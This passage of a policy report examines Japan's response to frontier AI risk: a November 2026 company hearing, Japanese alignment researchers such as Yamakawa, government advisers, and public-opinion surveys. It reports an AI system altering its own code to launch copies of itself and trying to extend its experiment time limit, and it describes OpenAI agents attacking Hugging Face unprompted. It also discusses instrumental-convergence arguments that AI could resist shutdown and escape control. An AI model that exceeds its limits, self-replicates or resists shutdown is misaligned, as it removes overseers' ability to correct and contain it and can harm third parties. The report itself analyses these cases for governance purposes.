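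NTT, Japan's largest telecommunications group, gave a much darker warning in April 2024, in a joint proposal on generative AI with the Yomiuri newspaper group. The two companies feared that unchecked AI could destroy trust between people and, in the worst case, lead to war and the collapse of democracy and social order. They called for laws to protect elections and national security from abuse of AI. The catastrophe they described would come from disinformation and competition for people's attention, so a law to prevent it would look quite different from one on biological weapons or on AI agents that escape human control.

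Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up, has seen one of its own systems get around its limits. In August 2024 the company presented the AI Scientist, which used language models to propose research ideas, run experiments and write papers. In one test the system changed its code so that it kept starting new copies of itself. In another, an experiment exceeded the researchers' time limit, and the system tried to extend the limit instead of making its code faster. Sakana AI reported both incidents and recommended running such systems in a sealed environment.

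No one was hurt, and the system was probably just following a poor route to its goal. The example is still useful because the system drew on foreign models such as GPT-4o, while Sakana AI's own software let it run experiments unattended. Under the November outline, the provider of the original model would be mainly responsible for the precautions. That provider can make the model refuse dangerous requests, but it cannot easily supervise what another company's software lets the model do.

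None of these companies joined the 2024 Seoul promise on severe risks, though it was not limited to American frontier companies: South Korea's Naver and Samsung both joined. SoftBank, NTT and Preferred Networks instead agreed to report under the Hiroshima code, and Sakana AI signed the Paris Call. The main point of the Seoul promise was a commitment to stop developing a model at a particular level of danger, which answering the Hiroshima questionnaire does not require.

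Japanese companies have a fair excuse for this. Few of their models come close to the frontier, and someone who wants help with a weapon will probably choose the most capable model available. The excuse is weaker for a company that builds agents on foreign frontier models, because those agents can be nearly as capable as American ones.

### The hearing of 11 November 2026

The review working group heard from three Japanese companies (NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions) and from Google and the Japanese arms of Anthropic and OpenAI. The meeting was closed, according to SBS. 日本時事新聞 reports that the Cabinet Office had asked the companies how they viewed AI risks (including cyberattacks and CBRNE terrorism), what they were doing about safety, and what laws or guidelines they thought Japan needed.

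The Cabinet Office later published four of the six papers and marked those from Sakana AI and OpenAI Japan "非公開" (not public). 日本時事新聞 could not extract the text of NTT's paper, so its account covers only the other three published papers. OpenAI's paper is the most regrettable omission, because the company's agents had caused the summer's most serious incident. A company may have good reasons to keep its security details private, but they rarely apply to its opinion on what the law should require.

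American software companies had generally liked Japan's voluntary approach. In May 2023 their trade group, BSA (2023), praised the government for supporting industry's own efforts. At the hearing, however, Anthropic Japan called voluntary efforts by developers "不十分" (insufficient) and supported clear rules and government supervision, but only for companies that develop the most advanced models.

Anthropic Japan wanted the law to require reports of serious incidents and a risk report every six months. It also proposed that authorities in several countries accept the same model evaluation and the same report, and that reports under the Hiroshima AI Process count towards a company's legal duties in Japan.

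Anthropic probably did not develop this position specifically for Japan. Axios' *Anthropic proposes transparency policy framework* (2025) reports that in July 2025 the company had proposed transparency duties that could apply at state, national or international level, but warned that "rigid government-imposed standards" would be counterproductive because testing methods soon go out of date. By June 2026 it wanted compulsory testing for models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The source for this is a consultancy's blog post, Digital Applied's *Anthropic's AI Policy Blueprint* (2026), but it fits the principles for legislation that Amodei published in November.

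The proposal also suits Anthropic commercially, because a large developer can afford a compliance department and would save money if every country accepted the same reports. But the rules would apply to Anthropic too, and a company that only wanted to avoid scrutiny would be unlikely to volunteer to report every six months.

Google was more cautious, advising Japan to avoid "硬直的なアプローチ" (a rigid approach) and not to impose requirements that companies must meet before offering a model. If the government required incident reports, Google wanted them to fit the existing system for reporting cyberattacks and to cover only cases such as those that actually caused serious harm in Japan.

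Using one reporting system for cyberattacks is sensible, since a company dealing with a break-in should not have to report it to two offices. But the existing system might miss a case in which a model gives someone instructions for making a pathogen, because that is not a cyberattack. Google's rule limiting reports to actual harm is a worse idea. Airlines report near misses so that investigators can learn from them without waiting for a crash, but under Google's rule, a developer whose agent escaped from a test and was caught an hour later would not have to report it.

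Google also wanted safety standards to apply to every provider, regardless of size, nationality or whether it publishes its model weights. That would put similar demands on rivals that give their models away, but Google also publishes some open-weight models. The request has a good safety reason too, because small developers' models can also be dangerous.

SB Intuitions accepted that the government might require reports, but wanted it to ask only for what it needed and to avoid excessive demands for trade secrets. Its main concern was fairness. It argued that if the rules did not cover foreign companies and servers, the burden would fall on developers in Japan that were already taking precautions. SoftBank owned SB Intuitions, which wanted strict treatment of foreign providers, but also held a large stake in one of those providers.

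### What the companies asked for and what they got

The outline gave each of the three companies something it had requested. The table compares their requests with the group's draft of 18 November and the outline of 27 November.

| Company | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Japan | Rules only for frontier developers | Largely met, but the duties fall on providers of services |
| Anthropic Japan | A risk report every six months | Not among the listed duties |
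| Anthropic Japan | Reports that count in several countries | Compatibility with foreign rules is an aim; no promise to accept Hiroshima reports |
| Google | No duties before release | No approval or compulsory testing, but providers must take precautions |
| Google | Reports only of cases such as actual serious harm in Japan | Rejected in part, since a concrete risk also counts |
| Google | The same standards for all providers | Capability and use in Japan decide; open-weight models remain a problem |
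| SB Intuitions | Limited reports and protection for trade secrets | Accepted in principle |
| SB Intuitions | Equal treatment of foreign providers | Accepted in principle; enforcement abroad is unsettled |

Anthropic Japan went further than the government on regular reports, proposing that officials receive an account of a model's risks twice a year. Under the government's proposal, officials would learn about a model only when something went wrong or when they thought to ask. Regular reports would be especially useful to a government with few experts of its own, because it may not know which questions to ask. The 2024 draft law had included regular reports, so the idea was not new to the working group.

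Google had asked for a narrower approach to near misses, but the outline still covers concrete risks, according to Infobae.

### Did the companies influence the outline?

The overlap between the companies' requests and the outline is weak evidence that the companies influenced it. At the same meeting where they spoke, officials presented a draft that already contained the plan's main duties and the penalties for disobeying orders, and that already applied only to highly capable AI. Anthropic Japan's support may have reassured officials, but its presentation that day cannot have given them the idea for these provisions.

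Much the same is true of SB Intuitions' complaint about foreign providers, which members of the working group had already raised on 28 October.

The changes officials made in the following week are more likely to reflect the companies' influence. The draft of 18 November added passages on protecting trade secrets, avoiding duplicate paperwork and keeping Japanese rules in line with foreign ones. All three match requests from the hearing. But businesses had made similar requests in the consultation of January 2025, and any official drafting a law on foreign technology companies would probably have thought of them. The companies may have affected the wording or emphasis without changing the policy.

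The draft of 18 November also ruled out direct penalties, which members had raised as a possibility three weeks earlier. This change is more important, and most companies would welcome it, but none of the three companies asked for it in the requests that 日本時事新聞 reported. OpenAI Japan or Sakana AI may have asked for it in the papers that the Cabinet Office withheld, or the members may have preferred the method Japan had used during the pandemic. The working group considered the draft by correspondence, so there was no meeting at which members might have explained the choice.

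Japanese companies also have better ways to reach the government than a hearing. Yosuke Okada, the chief executive of ABEJA, belongs to the working group alongside Naganuma. He also sits on the expert panel above it, as do Sakana AI's co-founder Ren Ito and the president of Sakura Internet, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes of an April 2026 meeting. Sakana AI could therefore raise its concerns with the panel even if no one outside the company read its paper.

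No foreign developer has a seat on the working group, although the proposed duties would fall mainly on them. This gives the group some independence from the companies it plans to regulate, and makes the hearing more important to those companies. Foreign developers can still lobby officials privately or through the American government. The next draft may offer better evidence of their influence, because officials have yet to settle the capability threshold, the deadline for reporting harm and the size of the fine. If officials moved one of these towards something that only one company had requested, it would be much harder to explain as a coincidence.

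## Who in Japan has taken up the warnings, and who disputes them?

A small group of researchers in Japan takes seriously the idea that AI could escape human control and threaten humanity. One of them, Hiroshi Yamakawa, wants people to prepare for living with superintelligent AI that they cannot fully control. The experts who advise the government seldom dispute the warnings outright. Their published discussions are mostly about growth, trust and nearer-term harms, such as fake videos and children's dependence on chatbots.

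### The signatories

The Center for AI Safety displays several hundred signatories of its May 2023 statement on extinction. At least eight of them gave a Japanese affiliation, and the centre classes seven of the eight as AI scientists:

- Satoshi Kurihara and Koichi Takahashi, of Keio University;
- Yamakawa, who chairs the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a non-profit that studies brain-inspired AI;
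- Ryota Kanai, chief executive of Araya, a company that works on AI and neuroscience;
- Yoshihiko Nakamura, professor emeritus at the University of Tokyo;
- Takafumi Matsumaru, a professor of robotics at Waseda University;
- Rafal Rzepka, of Hokkaido University;
- Kazuhiko Shibuya, of Globiz Professional University.

Eight people from Japan signed the statement, compared with at least five from South Korea, which has less than half as many people, so the Japanese turnout was low but not strikingly so. An American group produced the statement, and the count probably depends partly on who had contacts there. The signatories include an American congressman and Taiwan's digital minister, but none of those from Japan held political office.

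Three prominent government advisers are not among the displayed names: Yutaka Matsuo, who chairs the government's AI panels; Arisa Ema, who studies AI governance at the University of Tokyo; and Hiroaki Kitano, a senior technologist at Sony. Their absence is little evidence of what they believe. Matsuo had begun chairing the AI Strategy Council less than three weeks before the statement came out, and an official adviser might well avoid signing a petition whatever he thinks of it.

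The later letters are weaker evidence of expert opinion in Japan. The October 2025 statement on superintelligence has far too many signatories for all of them to be specialists. The July 2026 letter came from employees of frontier AI companies, most of which are American.

### A small alignment community

Three of the eight signatories help run the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), a Japanese group that works on making AI act in line with human values. Its chair, Takahashi, lists Kanai as a co-founder and Yamakawa as a director (Takahashi 2024). At the time, the group had about 100 active volunteer members in its online workspace and ran webinars and study groups. Its outside adviser was Dan Hendrycks, head of the Center for AI Safety. A separate group, AI Safety Tokyo, has held study meetings in English.

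These researchers are few, but they have some contact with policymakers. OIST's *WCCI 2024 Open Forum on AI Governance* (2024) gives the programme of a public meeting in Yokohama on 30 June 2024. In the morning, Takahashi and Kurihara spoke about the future and dangers of AI, alongside Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, another well-known scientist who has warned of catastrophe. The afternoon speakers included Kitano, an official from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, and Akiko Murakami, the director of Japan AISI. About a month later, the government's panel on AI legislation held its first meeting, with Murakami as deputy chair, and nobody there raised loss of control by name. Murakami had been on the same programme as people giving such warnings, but her colleagues on the panel may not have heard them.

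Other alignment work in Japan is more technical. *AI alignment language* (Tamori, Yoshizawa and Mogi, 2024) describes a programming language in which developers would state an AI system's goals and ethical limits precisely. This would make developers' intentions easier to check, but it would not ensure that the system follows them, because today's language models learn their behaviour from data and can break written rules.

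### Yamakawa's case for coexistence

Yamakawa worked at Fujitsu's laboratories and founded an AI laboratory at the internet company Dwango before he helped start the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative in 2015. According to his own biography, he is a principal researcher at the University of Tokyo's graduate school of engineering, where Matsuo is a professor.

Yamakawa's argument begins with instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI system is more likely to reach its goal, whatever that goal is, if nobody switches it off. An advanced system could therefore start to protect itself without being asked to, and so escape human control. *Proposing a Vision for the "Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement"* (Yamakawa, 2025) treats this as a risk to human existence.

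Yamakawa also thinks there may be little time to prevent it. AI Alignment Network's *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report* records him telling an audience in the summer of 2025 that superintelligence had become unavoidable because AI was speeding up its own development. He concluded that people should prepare to live with superintelligence, whereas Dario Amodei, who made a similar observation about AI building AI a year later, concluded that companies should slow down.

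He had been less certain in an earlier paper, *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches*. He acknowledged that superintelligence might take more than a century, that humanity might decide to stop building it, or that a revolutionary method of control might be found. In any of those cases, his proposed research might go unused. He wanted researchers to start from the premise that people cannot control superintelligence as they wish, and to look for ways to improve humanity's chances of survival and welfare.

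In June 2025 he turned the idea into a public appeal, *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto*. Signatories declare that humanity's most promising course is for humans and AIs to "live in symbiosis and flourish together" while protecting each other's well-being and averting catastrophic risks. In the accompanying text, the organisers write that the West focuses on guardrails and alignment, and that such one-sided control may fail as AI becomes more general and autonomous. They present coexistence as a Japanese contribution, drawn from a tradition of welcoming robots as companions.

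The early signatories of *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* included the science fiction writer Satoshi Hase, the manga artist Yamada Cucumber and Mark S. Miller, chief scientist of the software company Agoric. The organisers hoped to gather thousands of signatures. Hitoshi Matsubara, a former president of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, also endorsed the manifesto early. He has wanted to build the cartoon robot Astro Boy since childhood, according to AI Alignment Network's *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue*. In 2023, the government's advisers had cited Astro Boy as a reason to expect that Japan would take to AI easily.

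The work continues inside the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN). In a notice dated 1 January 2026, ALIGN (2026) announced a chapter on coexistence, chaired by Yamakawa, and invited researchers who work on "AI immune systems" and on ethics that might emerge among machines. ALIGN's *The 2nd Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report* describes a meeting on AI immune systems held in Tokyo in July 2025. The name suggests defences that would find and contain a harmful AI much as a body deals with an infection. The chapter had not settled its mission when it opened, so it is too early to judge it by results.

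### Does coexistence avoid the control problem?

One reader of the manifesto objected that people could coexist on equal terms with a superintelligence only if someone first solved the alignment or control problem. Otherwise, the reader wrote, the superintelligence would eventually do something catastrophic.

Another reader defended Yamakawa, arguing that he also wants more resources for alignment and control, and that the coexistence need not be equal. In this reader's view, the research would matter most if superintelligence turned out to be neither fully aligned with human interests nor fully opposed to them. This is sensible, but not quite what the organisers wrote, since they described humans and AIs pursuing well-being "on equal terms".

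The objection is right that an AI powerful enough to destroy humanity, but which chooses to protect it, is already aligned in the way that matters most. Yamakawa answers with his Benevolent Convergence Hypothesis, which holds that advanced AI may develop benevolent values by itself under certain conditions. If so, somebody still has to identify and create those conditions, which is a large part of the alignment problem.

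The comparison with nature doesn't help much either. Bees and flowers get along because each supplies something the other needs, but Yamakawa, according to his defender, accepts that people could offer little to an all-powerful AI.

His proposal is much more persuasive as insurance. A coastal town with a sea wall still plans how to evacuate, and nobody thinks this proves the wall is useless. If control has a fair chance of failing, a few researchers should be thinking about what would happen next, and the cost is tiny compared with what companies spend on making AI more capable.

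But the insurance could backfire if people mistake it for the main plan, because someone who believes that superintelligence is unavoidable has less reason to support slowing it down. The signatories in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* assume that governments can still keep companies from building it. Equal terms would also be awkward in practice. Developers who signed the Paris Call in November 2026 promised to have ways of shutting their systems down, and an AI that people can switch off at will hardly seems to be their equal.

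Knowing the culture sometimes makes Yamakawa's views easier to follow. Kadoi, a member of ALIGN's community, describes a Japanese expectation, familiar from animated films, that people can build an affinity with robots and AI, and links a personal interest in coexistence to animism and polytheism. This outlook may well affect how people in Japan feel about the warnings, but it is not evidence of how a model will behave. It has not made Yamakawa complacent, since he signed the statement on extinction.

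### What the government's advisers say

The expert panel under the AI Promotion Act met in September and November 2025 to discuss the first AI Basic Plan. Unlike the minutes of the earlier panel on legislation, the official summaries name each speaker. No speaker in either summary mentions extinction or loss of control. But the members were discussing a plan to promote AI, and officials recorded only the main opinions, so a member may hold a strong view on catastrophe that the summaries do not show.

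Matsuo spoke mostly about competition. At the first meeting he said Japan could compete with the rest of the world if it had the right strategy, and that the time had come to fight back, according to the Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第１回）議事概要* (2025). In November he called AI the central pillar of Japan's future growth and said it needed very careful and responsible handling.

Kitano does expect AI to change the world profoundly. He told the panel that some Silicon Valley companies intend AI and robots to make work optional, and that Japan needed a "big picture" for such a world. In it, machines might earn about 30 per cent of national income by themselves. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, he said in November that AI was starting to make scientific discoveries on its own and that the leading country might keep all the gains. His practical worries about AI behaving unpredictably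 were more modest. He thought a chatbot that suddenly refuses to answer could upset a young person who confides in it, and that not knowing why AI behaves as it does makes it harder to trust in industry.

These remarks overlap with the warnings. If AI can find a new drug without supervision, it may also be able to find a new poison, so a country that expects such drugs should also prepare for such poisons. From the same premise, Kitano drew the economic conclusion that Japan must not lose the race.

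Ema's concerns are about trust and fairness. She wanted the plan to respect each person's dignity, and warned that AI trained on existing data could make life harder for people already disadvantaged. She asked the government to add "trustworthy" to its goal of becoming the easiest country in which to develop and use AI. She thinks Japan has earned respect abroad by mediating between the American emphasis on innovation and the European one on regulation.

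She defended Japan's flexible soft law, but thought it needed incentives to work. Investors might favour companies that govern their AI well, as some already favour companies with good environmental records. That could influence a Japanese manufacturer, but would do less to restrain a frontier developer that raises most of its money abroad. Still, SoftBank's large stake in OpenAI shows that Japanese investors can sometimes have influence.

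Several other members named risks that are already visible:

- Shinichi Yamaguchi, who studies online communication, feared a surge of fake videos and of foreign influence campaigns written in natural Japanese.
- Yuko Harayama, of the Global Partnership on AI's Tokyo centre, was worried about dependence, emotional manipulation and social isolation.
- Yohei Sadoshima, who runs a creative agency, described artists who fear that AI companies are copying their work, and newer artists who work with AI but hold back from releasing the results for fear of criticism.

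Harayama said that no generation had grown up with AI tools before and that some of the damage might be irreversible, so the government should act before the effects on children became apparent. Those who warn of catastrophe reason in the same way. Someone who accepts her argument for teenagers needs a further reason to reject it for loss of control of AI, such as a belief that the danger is much less likely.

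Naoto Ikegai, one of the lawyers behind the 2024 draft law, was the adviser who came closest to proposing rules for frontier AI. In September he asked for a specific code of conduct for developers of large foundation models. In November he wanted the government to check whether companies were following its guidelines, and to have the most influential model providers report on their progress. He also suggested numerical targets for safety, including a budget and staff for Japan AISI modelled on those of its foreign counterparts. A year later he was helping to revise the AI Promotion Act.

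Murakami, who heads a safety institute, told the panel in November that Japan's longer-term plans should cover artificial general intelligence. She also said the real purpose was to strengthen the country through innovation, and that her institute should not confine itself to safety. The last remark is striking given her role, though her job depends on ministries that mostly want AI to spread.

### Two arguments that deserve an answer

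The strongest argument for the advisers' priorities is that Japan has little influence over the most dangerous systems. Yusuke Hayashi, a director of ALIGN who is on the other side of the debate, made much the same observation in his slides *AIアライメントの新たな地平* (2025). He wrote that only San Francisco and the area from Beijing to Shanghai were developing artificial general intelligence, and that only the companies and governments trying to build it give alignment serious attention. Japan lacks the power to build it, so it concentrates on its own AI governance and on gathering information from the United States.

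A government with limited money might reasonably spend it on fraud, fake videos and a shrinking workforce, where its efforts make an obvious difference. That is a good reason not to launch an expensive national alignment programme to rival OpenAI's, but it doesn't justify neglecting preparation. Japanese banks and hospitals run on the same internet as American ones, so an escaped agent could harm them wherever it was built. Japan also has little influence over earthquakes, yet it prepares for them better than almost any other country. It can do more about AI, since it can demand reports and choose what it buys.

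Researchers who warn of catastrophe have to show that it is likely enough to matter. The instrumental convergence argument explains how an AI might come to resist control, but not how often this will happen in real systems. Today's models may have no lasting goals to protect, and developers can train them to accept being shut down. Nobody in Japan or elsewhere has a reliable way to estimate the probability of catastrophe from these considerations.

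In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to, which strengthened a milder version of the warning. Such behaviour can be explained without a will to survive, since a system can do serious damage by pursuing a goal too literally. It is therefore reasonable to require containment, incident reports and reliable shutdown now, even if talk of extinction seems far-fetched. The advisers' 2025 approach gave too little weight to this risk, and the government's November 2026 proposals begin to correct that.

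### The press, the opposition and public debate

By October 2026 the subject had reached a general audience. News On Japan's *Rapid AI Advances Raise Questions Over Safety* summarises a discussion with Yoichi Onishi of the broadcaster TBS. The discussion starts with AI's contributions to mathematics, video games and biology, then moves to self-improving AI and the OpenAI attack in July. Ranmaru Kishitani, an education entrepreneur, said self-improving AI could develop in directions nobody can predict. Onishi agreed that the risks were serious but also expected large benefits.

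Onishi explained the attack with a marathon analogy. A person told to finish first trains harder, but an AI might take a taxi for part of the course because nobody said it couldn't. This is a good explanation for viewers who have never heard of alignment, and it doesn't require them to imagine a machine that hates people. It also shows why a list of forbidden actions is an unreliable safeguard, since the people writing it have to anticipate loopholes like the taxi.

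The Yomiuri newspaper group had already taken a public position in April 2024, in its joint proposal with NTT. Its main concern in the proposal was trust in information, where a newspaper company has a particular stake.

In the Diet, the Communist Party objected to the AI Promotion Act over military AI. Ema raised the same subject from a less partisan position at the panel's first meeting. She said the draft plan covered security and military matters that Japan had not discussed enough, and asked for an open forum with officials, companies, universities and people who would be directly affected. Such a forum would be just as useful for discussing loss of control, because the people who worry most about it and the people who write the rules have so far mostly met at conferences.

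## What do people in Japan think about AI risk?

People in Japan are less worried about AI than Americans and about as worried as Germans. They are also among the least likely in the world to think current safeguards are good enough, and most of them want AI regulated. Two of the largest international surveys had no question about catastrophe, so they don't measure how many people in Japan expect one. Officials have often cited public anxiety, but mostly as a reason to reassure people so that they use AI more.

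### General unease

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people in 25 countries about AI in the first half of 2025 (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, *How People Around the World View AI*, 2025). Interviewers in Japan asked people by telephone whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life" made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both.

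In Japan, 28 per cent of people surveyed were mainly concerned about AI, 16 per cent were mainly excited and 55 per cent were equally concerned and excited. In the United States, 50 per cent were mainly concerned. Ignorance of AI does not explain Japan's lower level of concern, since 53 per cent of Japanese respondents said they had heard or read a lot about it, the highest share in the survey. Among Japanese people aged 50 and over, 38 per cent were mainly concerned, compared with 14 per cent of those under 35.

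The accounting and consulting firm KPMG (2025) and the University of Melbourne ran a larger survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries. Human Resources Online's *New global study reveals high public adoption of AI across 47 countries* reports that each national sample matched the adult population by age, gender and region. The survey ran from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. In Japan, 41 per cent thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, slightly more than in the United States or Germany.

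The table compares Japan with the United States and the three largest EU countries, in percentages.

| Answer | Survey | Japan | US | Germany | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | Poushter and colleagues | 28 | 50 | 29 | 35 | 50 |
| Equally concerned and excited | Poushter and colleagues | 55 | 38 | 53 | 49 | 37 |
| More excited than concerned | Poushter and colleagues | 16 | 10 | 17 | 15 | 12 |
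| Trust own country to regulate AI | Poushter and colleagues | 41 | 44 | 70 | 47 | 37 |
| Benefits outweigh risks | KPMG | 41 | 35 | 37 | 33 | 41 |
| Current safeguards are adequate | KPMG | 23 | 29 | 33 | 32 | 43 |
| Current safeguards are not adequate | KPMG | 50 | 54 | 45 | 51 | 35 |

KPMG also asked how concerned people were about thirteen specific risks. In Japan, as in most countries, the greatest concern was either cybersecurity or the loss of human contact. But people in Japan were less concerned about cybersecurity than people in every other country surveyed except Saudi Arabia, Nigeria, Egypt and China. More than a year later, the government's most energetic response to frontier AI was about cybersecurity, so officials were hardly following public demand.

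### Two surveys that seem to disagree

The research company Ipsos (2026) published a survey of 32 countries in June 2026. In Japan, 47 per cent of respondents said AI products and services made them excited, and 31 per cent said they made them nervous. This survey and Pew's earlier one give opposite impressions of Japanese opinion, since the worried outnumbered the hopeful by nearly two to one in Pew's.

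This is partly because Pew asked people to weigh the two feelings against each other, while Ipsos asked about each separately. Ipsos respondents could therefore say that AI made them both excited and nervous, and many did. In India, 79 per cent said they were excited and 63 per cent said they were nervous. Pew counted people with mixed feelings as a separate group, which made up more than half of its sample in Japan.

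But the wording of the answers can't explain the whole difference between the two polls. Suppose the people who told Pew they were mainly excited would tell Ipsos only that they were excited, and those who were mainly concerned would say only that they were nervous. Suppose also that half of the people with mixed feelings would say yes to each of Ipsos's questions. Excitement would then be about 44 per cent and nervousness about 56 per cent. Changing the share of the mixed group who say yes would move both figures equally, so nervousness would stay 12 points ahead of excitement, whereas Ipsos found it 16 points behind.

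So something else must differ between the surveys, and there are several candidates:

- **The subject.** Ipsos asked about products and services, which may bring to mind a translation app. Pew asked about AI spreading through daily life, which may bring to mind a child who talks to a chatbot all evening.
- **The feeling.** A person can be concerned about what AI will do to schools or jobs without feeling nervous about using it.
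- **The sample.** Ipsos usually runs this survey online, and online samples tend to miss some of the oldest people, who are the most concerned.
- **The date.** More than a year separates the two surveys, and more people in Japan had probably used AI by the second.

Low personal use could also affect the answers. An official survey cited in 2025 found that only about a quarter of people in Japan had ever used generative AI. People who have never used a chatbot may have no strong feelings about it, and "equally concerned and excited" is an easy answer for them to give. In Ipsos's survey, however, 45 per cent of Japanese respondents said AI had significantly changed their daily lives. This suggests that Ipsos reached people with more experience of AI, that use had grown quickly, or both.

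### The habit of choosing the middle

Survey researchers have long noticed that Japanese respondents tend to choose middle options more often than Americans do, and the AI surveys fit that pattern. Of the 25 countries in the Pew survey, only South Korea had a larger share of people than Japan who were equally concerned and excited about AI. When KPMG asked about safeguards, 27 per cent of Japanese respondents gave neutral answers, compared with 17 per cent of Americans. Only Slovakia had a larger share of neutral answers than Japan, and Greece had the same share.

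Japan is also moderate in the Ipsos survey, which offers no middle position between excitement and nervousness. Neither feeling reached a majority in Japan, while South Koreans were much more excited (74 per cent) and Australians much more nervous (67 per cent).

One way to allow for this habit is to leave out the middle answers. Among the remaining respondents, about 64 per cent in Japan were mainly concerned, compared with 83 per cent in the United States and 63 per cent in Germany. The gap between Japan and the United States narrows but remains large, so Japan's lower concern is probably not just a result of how people answer surveys.

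In the United States, 54 per cent of people called safeguards inadequate, compared with 50 per cent in Japan. Among those who took a side, however, dissatisfaction was higher in Japan, at 68 per cent compared with 65 per cent in the United States. That difference is too small to be meaningful, but the figures do show that people who feel calm about AI are not necessarily confident in the rules.

A middle answer may be sincere. Someone who uses AI at work and worries about fake videos is both excited and concerned. Germans chose the mixed answer nearly as often as Japanese people did, and people don't usually attribute German opinion to a reluctance to take sides.

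### Are the rules good enough, and should there be more?

Few Japanese respondents to KPMG's survey expressed confidence in the rules on AI, though people can think the law is inadequate without being worried about AI. The survey asked whether they agreed that regulation is adequate, that current law helps make AI safe, that there are enough arrangements to protect people from problems, and that there are enough safeguards for them to feel comfortable. Averaged over the four statements, 23 per cent agreed, which tied Japan with Finland and New Zealand for the lowest score of any country surveyed.

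The government's panel on AI legislation had cited a figure of 13 per cent from an international survey that seems to have been an earlier edition of the same study. The increase to 23 per cent may reflect better opinions of the rules, but Japan was at the bottom both times.

The fieldwork ended months before the Diet passed the AI Promotion Act, so these answers were not judgements on it. In most advanced economies, including Japan, fewer than 17 per cent of respondents knew of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their own country. The 50 per cent who called safeguards inadequate were therefore mostly expressing an impression that nobody was in charge. That impression still matters, and in the case of loss of control it was correct.

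People who find the rules weak do not necessarily want more regulation, since they may fear that new rules would do more harm than good. In every country except India, a majority of KPMG's respondents (57 to 86 per cent) said AI needed regulation. The panel's older figure for Japan was 77 per cent. At least 60 per cent in every country, including Japan, also supported international laws on AI. These figures are a better measure of public opinion than the comments the government received on the panel's draft report, which came only from people who chose to send them.

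But people in Japan are divided over whether to trust their government to regulate AI. Poushter and colleagues report that 41 per cent trusted their own country to regulate it effectively, 39 per cent did not, and 21 per cent were unsure. In Germany, 70 per cent trusted their own country. Among Japanese respondents, 41 per cent also trusted the United States, 43 per cent trusted the European Union, and only 7 per cent trusted China.

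In Japan, 27 per cent of people were unsure whether they trusted the United States to regulate AI, and 37 per cent were unsure about the European Union, the highest figures in the survey on both questions. Many people in Japan seem not to have decided who should control AI, and a serious accident or a well-run response to one could still influence them. People in Japan who were mainly excited about AI were more likely to trust their own country to regulate it (52 per cent) than those who were mainly concerned (32 per cent).

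### Do people in Japan expect a catastrophe?

Pew's and KPMG's survey questions don't show how people in Japan view catastrophic risks from AI. Pew's published questions on AI covered how much people had heard about it, how it made them feel and whom they trusted to regulate it. KPMG's list of thirteen risks included job loss, misinformation, bias and harm to the environment, but not extinction, weapons of mass destruction or AI that escapes human control.

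Two items on the KPMG list come fairly close to the warnings about advanced AI. "System failure" could include a large accident, and "manipulation or harmful use" could include using AI to design a pathogen. But most respondents were probably thinking of a broken computer or a scam. The study also asked about specific uses of AI, which would have drawn people's attention to familiar products.

Ipsos's question about nervousness doesn't measure concern about catastrophic risk either. People may be nervous about AI products because they fear losing their jobs, while someone who expects superintelligence to end badly may be happy to use a translation app. The 31 per cent is therefore not a measure of how many people fear catastrophe, and the other 69 per cent have not necessarily considered the warnings and rejected them.

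A useful survey would need at least two questions about AI risk: how likely people think it is that AI will cause a very large number of deaths within a stated period, such as thirty years, and how high a priority the government should give to preventing it. The answers could easily differ, because a person may think a disaster very unlikely and still want the government to prepare for it, as people do with nuclear accidents. The 2023 statement on extinction addressed only priority, so signing it did not show how likely someone thought extinction was.

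The survey should also have a clear "don't know" option, because many people in Japan were unsure about easier questions. Someone who first hears from an interviewer that AI could cause human extinction may give an answer that means very little. It would help to ask the same people again some months later to see how many had changed their minds.

All three surveys came before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so they can't show whether that attack, or the television discussions of AI safety that followed, made people in Japan more worried.

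### Friendly robots and animism

A popular explanation for Japan's calm is that Japanese children grow up with kind robots such as Doraemon and Astro Boy, while Western children grow up with Frankenstein's monster and the Terminator. Some people add that animism, the belief that objects and natural things can have a spirit, makes it easier to accept a machine as a companion. The government's first AI advisers called the two cartoon robots an asset, and Hiroshi Yamakawa's manifesto on living with AI draws on the same tradition.

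Americans are nearly twice as likely as people in Japan to be mainly concerned, which seems to support this. But Germany has almost exactly the same figures as Japan, without Doraemon or a widespread animist tradition. In South Korea only 16 per cent were mainly concerned, and people in Israel, Nigeria, India and Turkey were also less worried than people in Japan. The United States, which tied with Italy for the highest level of concern, may be the unusual country rather than Japan.

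Ipsos's results do not fit the explanation well either. If affection for robots made people welcome AI, Japan should be among the more enthusiastic countries in Asia, but its 47 per cent is far below China's 83 per cent and Indonesia's 76 per cent. Japanese respondents' low nervousness does fit, but they are also not very excited.

Age differences are also evidence against the idea that cartoons made Japanese people less worried about AI. Astro Boy first appeared on television in 1963 and Doraemon in the 1970s, so many Japanese people over 50 watched one or both as children, yet they are the country's most worried age group. This does not prove that the cartoons had no effect, because older people are more worried than younger ones in most of the countries Pew surveyed. But Japan's 24-point age gap was among the largest in the survey. If the cartoons did reassure that generation, the effect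 was too weak to keep them from being more worried than younger people.

Psychologists tested the idea by studying attitudes towards robots long before ChatGPT. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues (2007) gave a questionnaire on negative attitudes towards robots to 467 people from seven countries. Japanese participants were less positive than the stereotype suggests, and Americans were the most positive. About half of the participants came from online communities for owners and fans of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, so the sample does not represent any country's population. Still, the result somewhat weakens the cultural explanation, because Japan did not come first even in this group.

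Karl MacDorman and colleagues (2009) compared staff at one Japanese and one American university, using a test of how quickly people associate one idea with another. The Japanese staff had much more experience of robots, but both groups associated weapons more strongly with robots than with humans, and both had more pleasant associations with humans. The researchers concluded that attitudes were too similar to explain why Japan uses so many robots, and suggested looking at factors such as economic structure and government policy.

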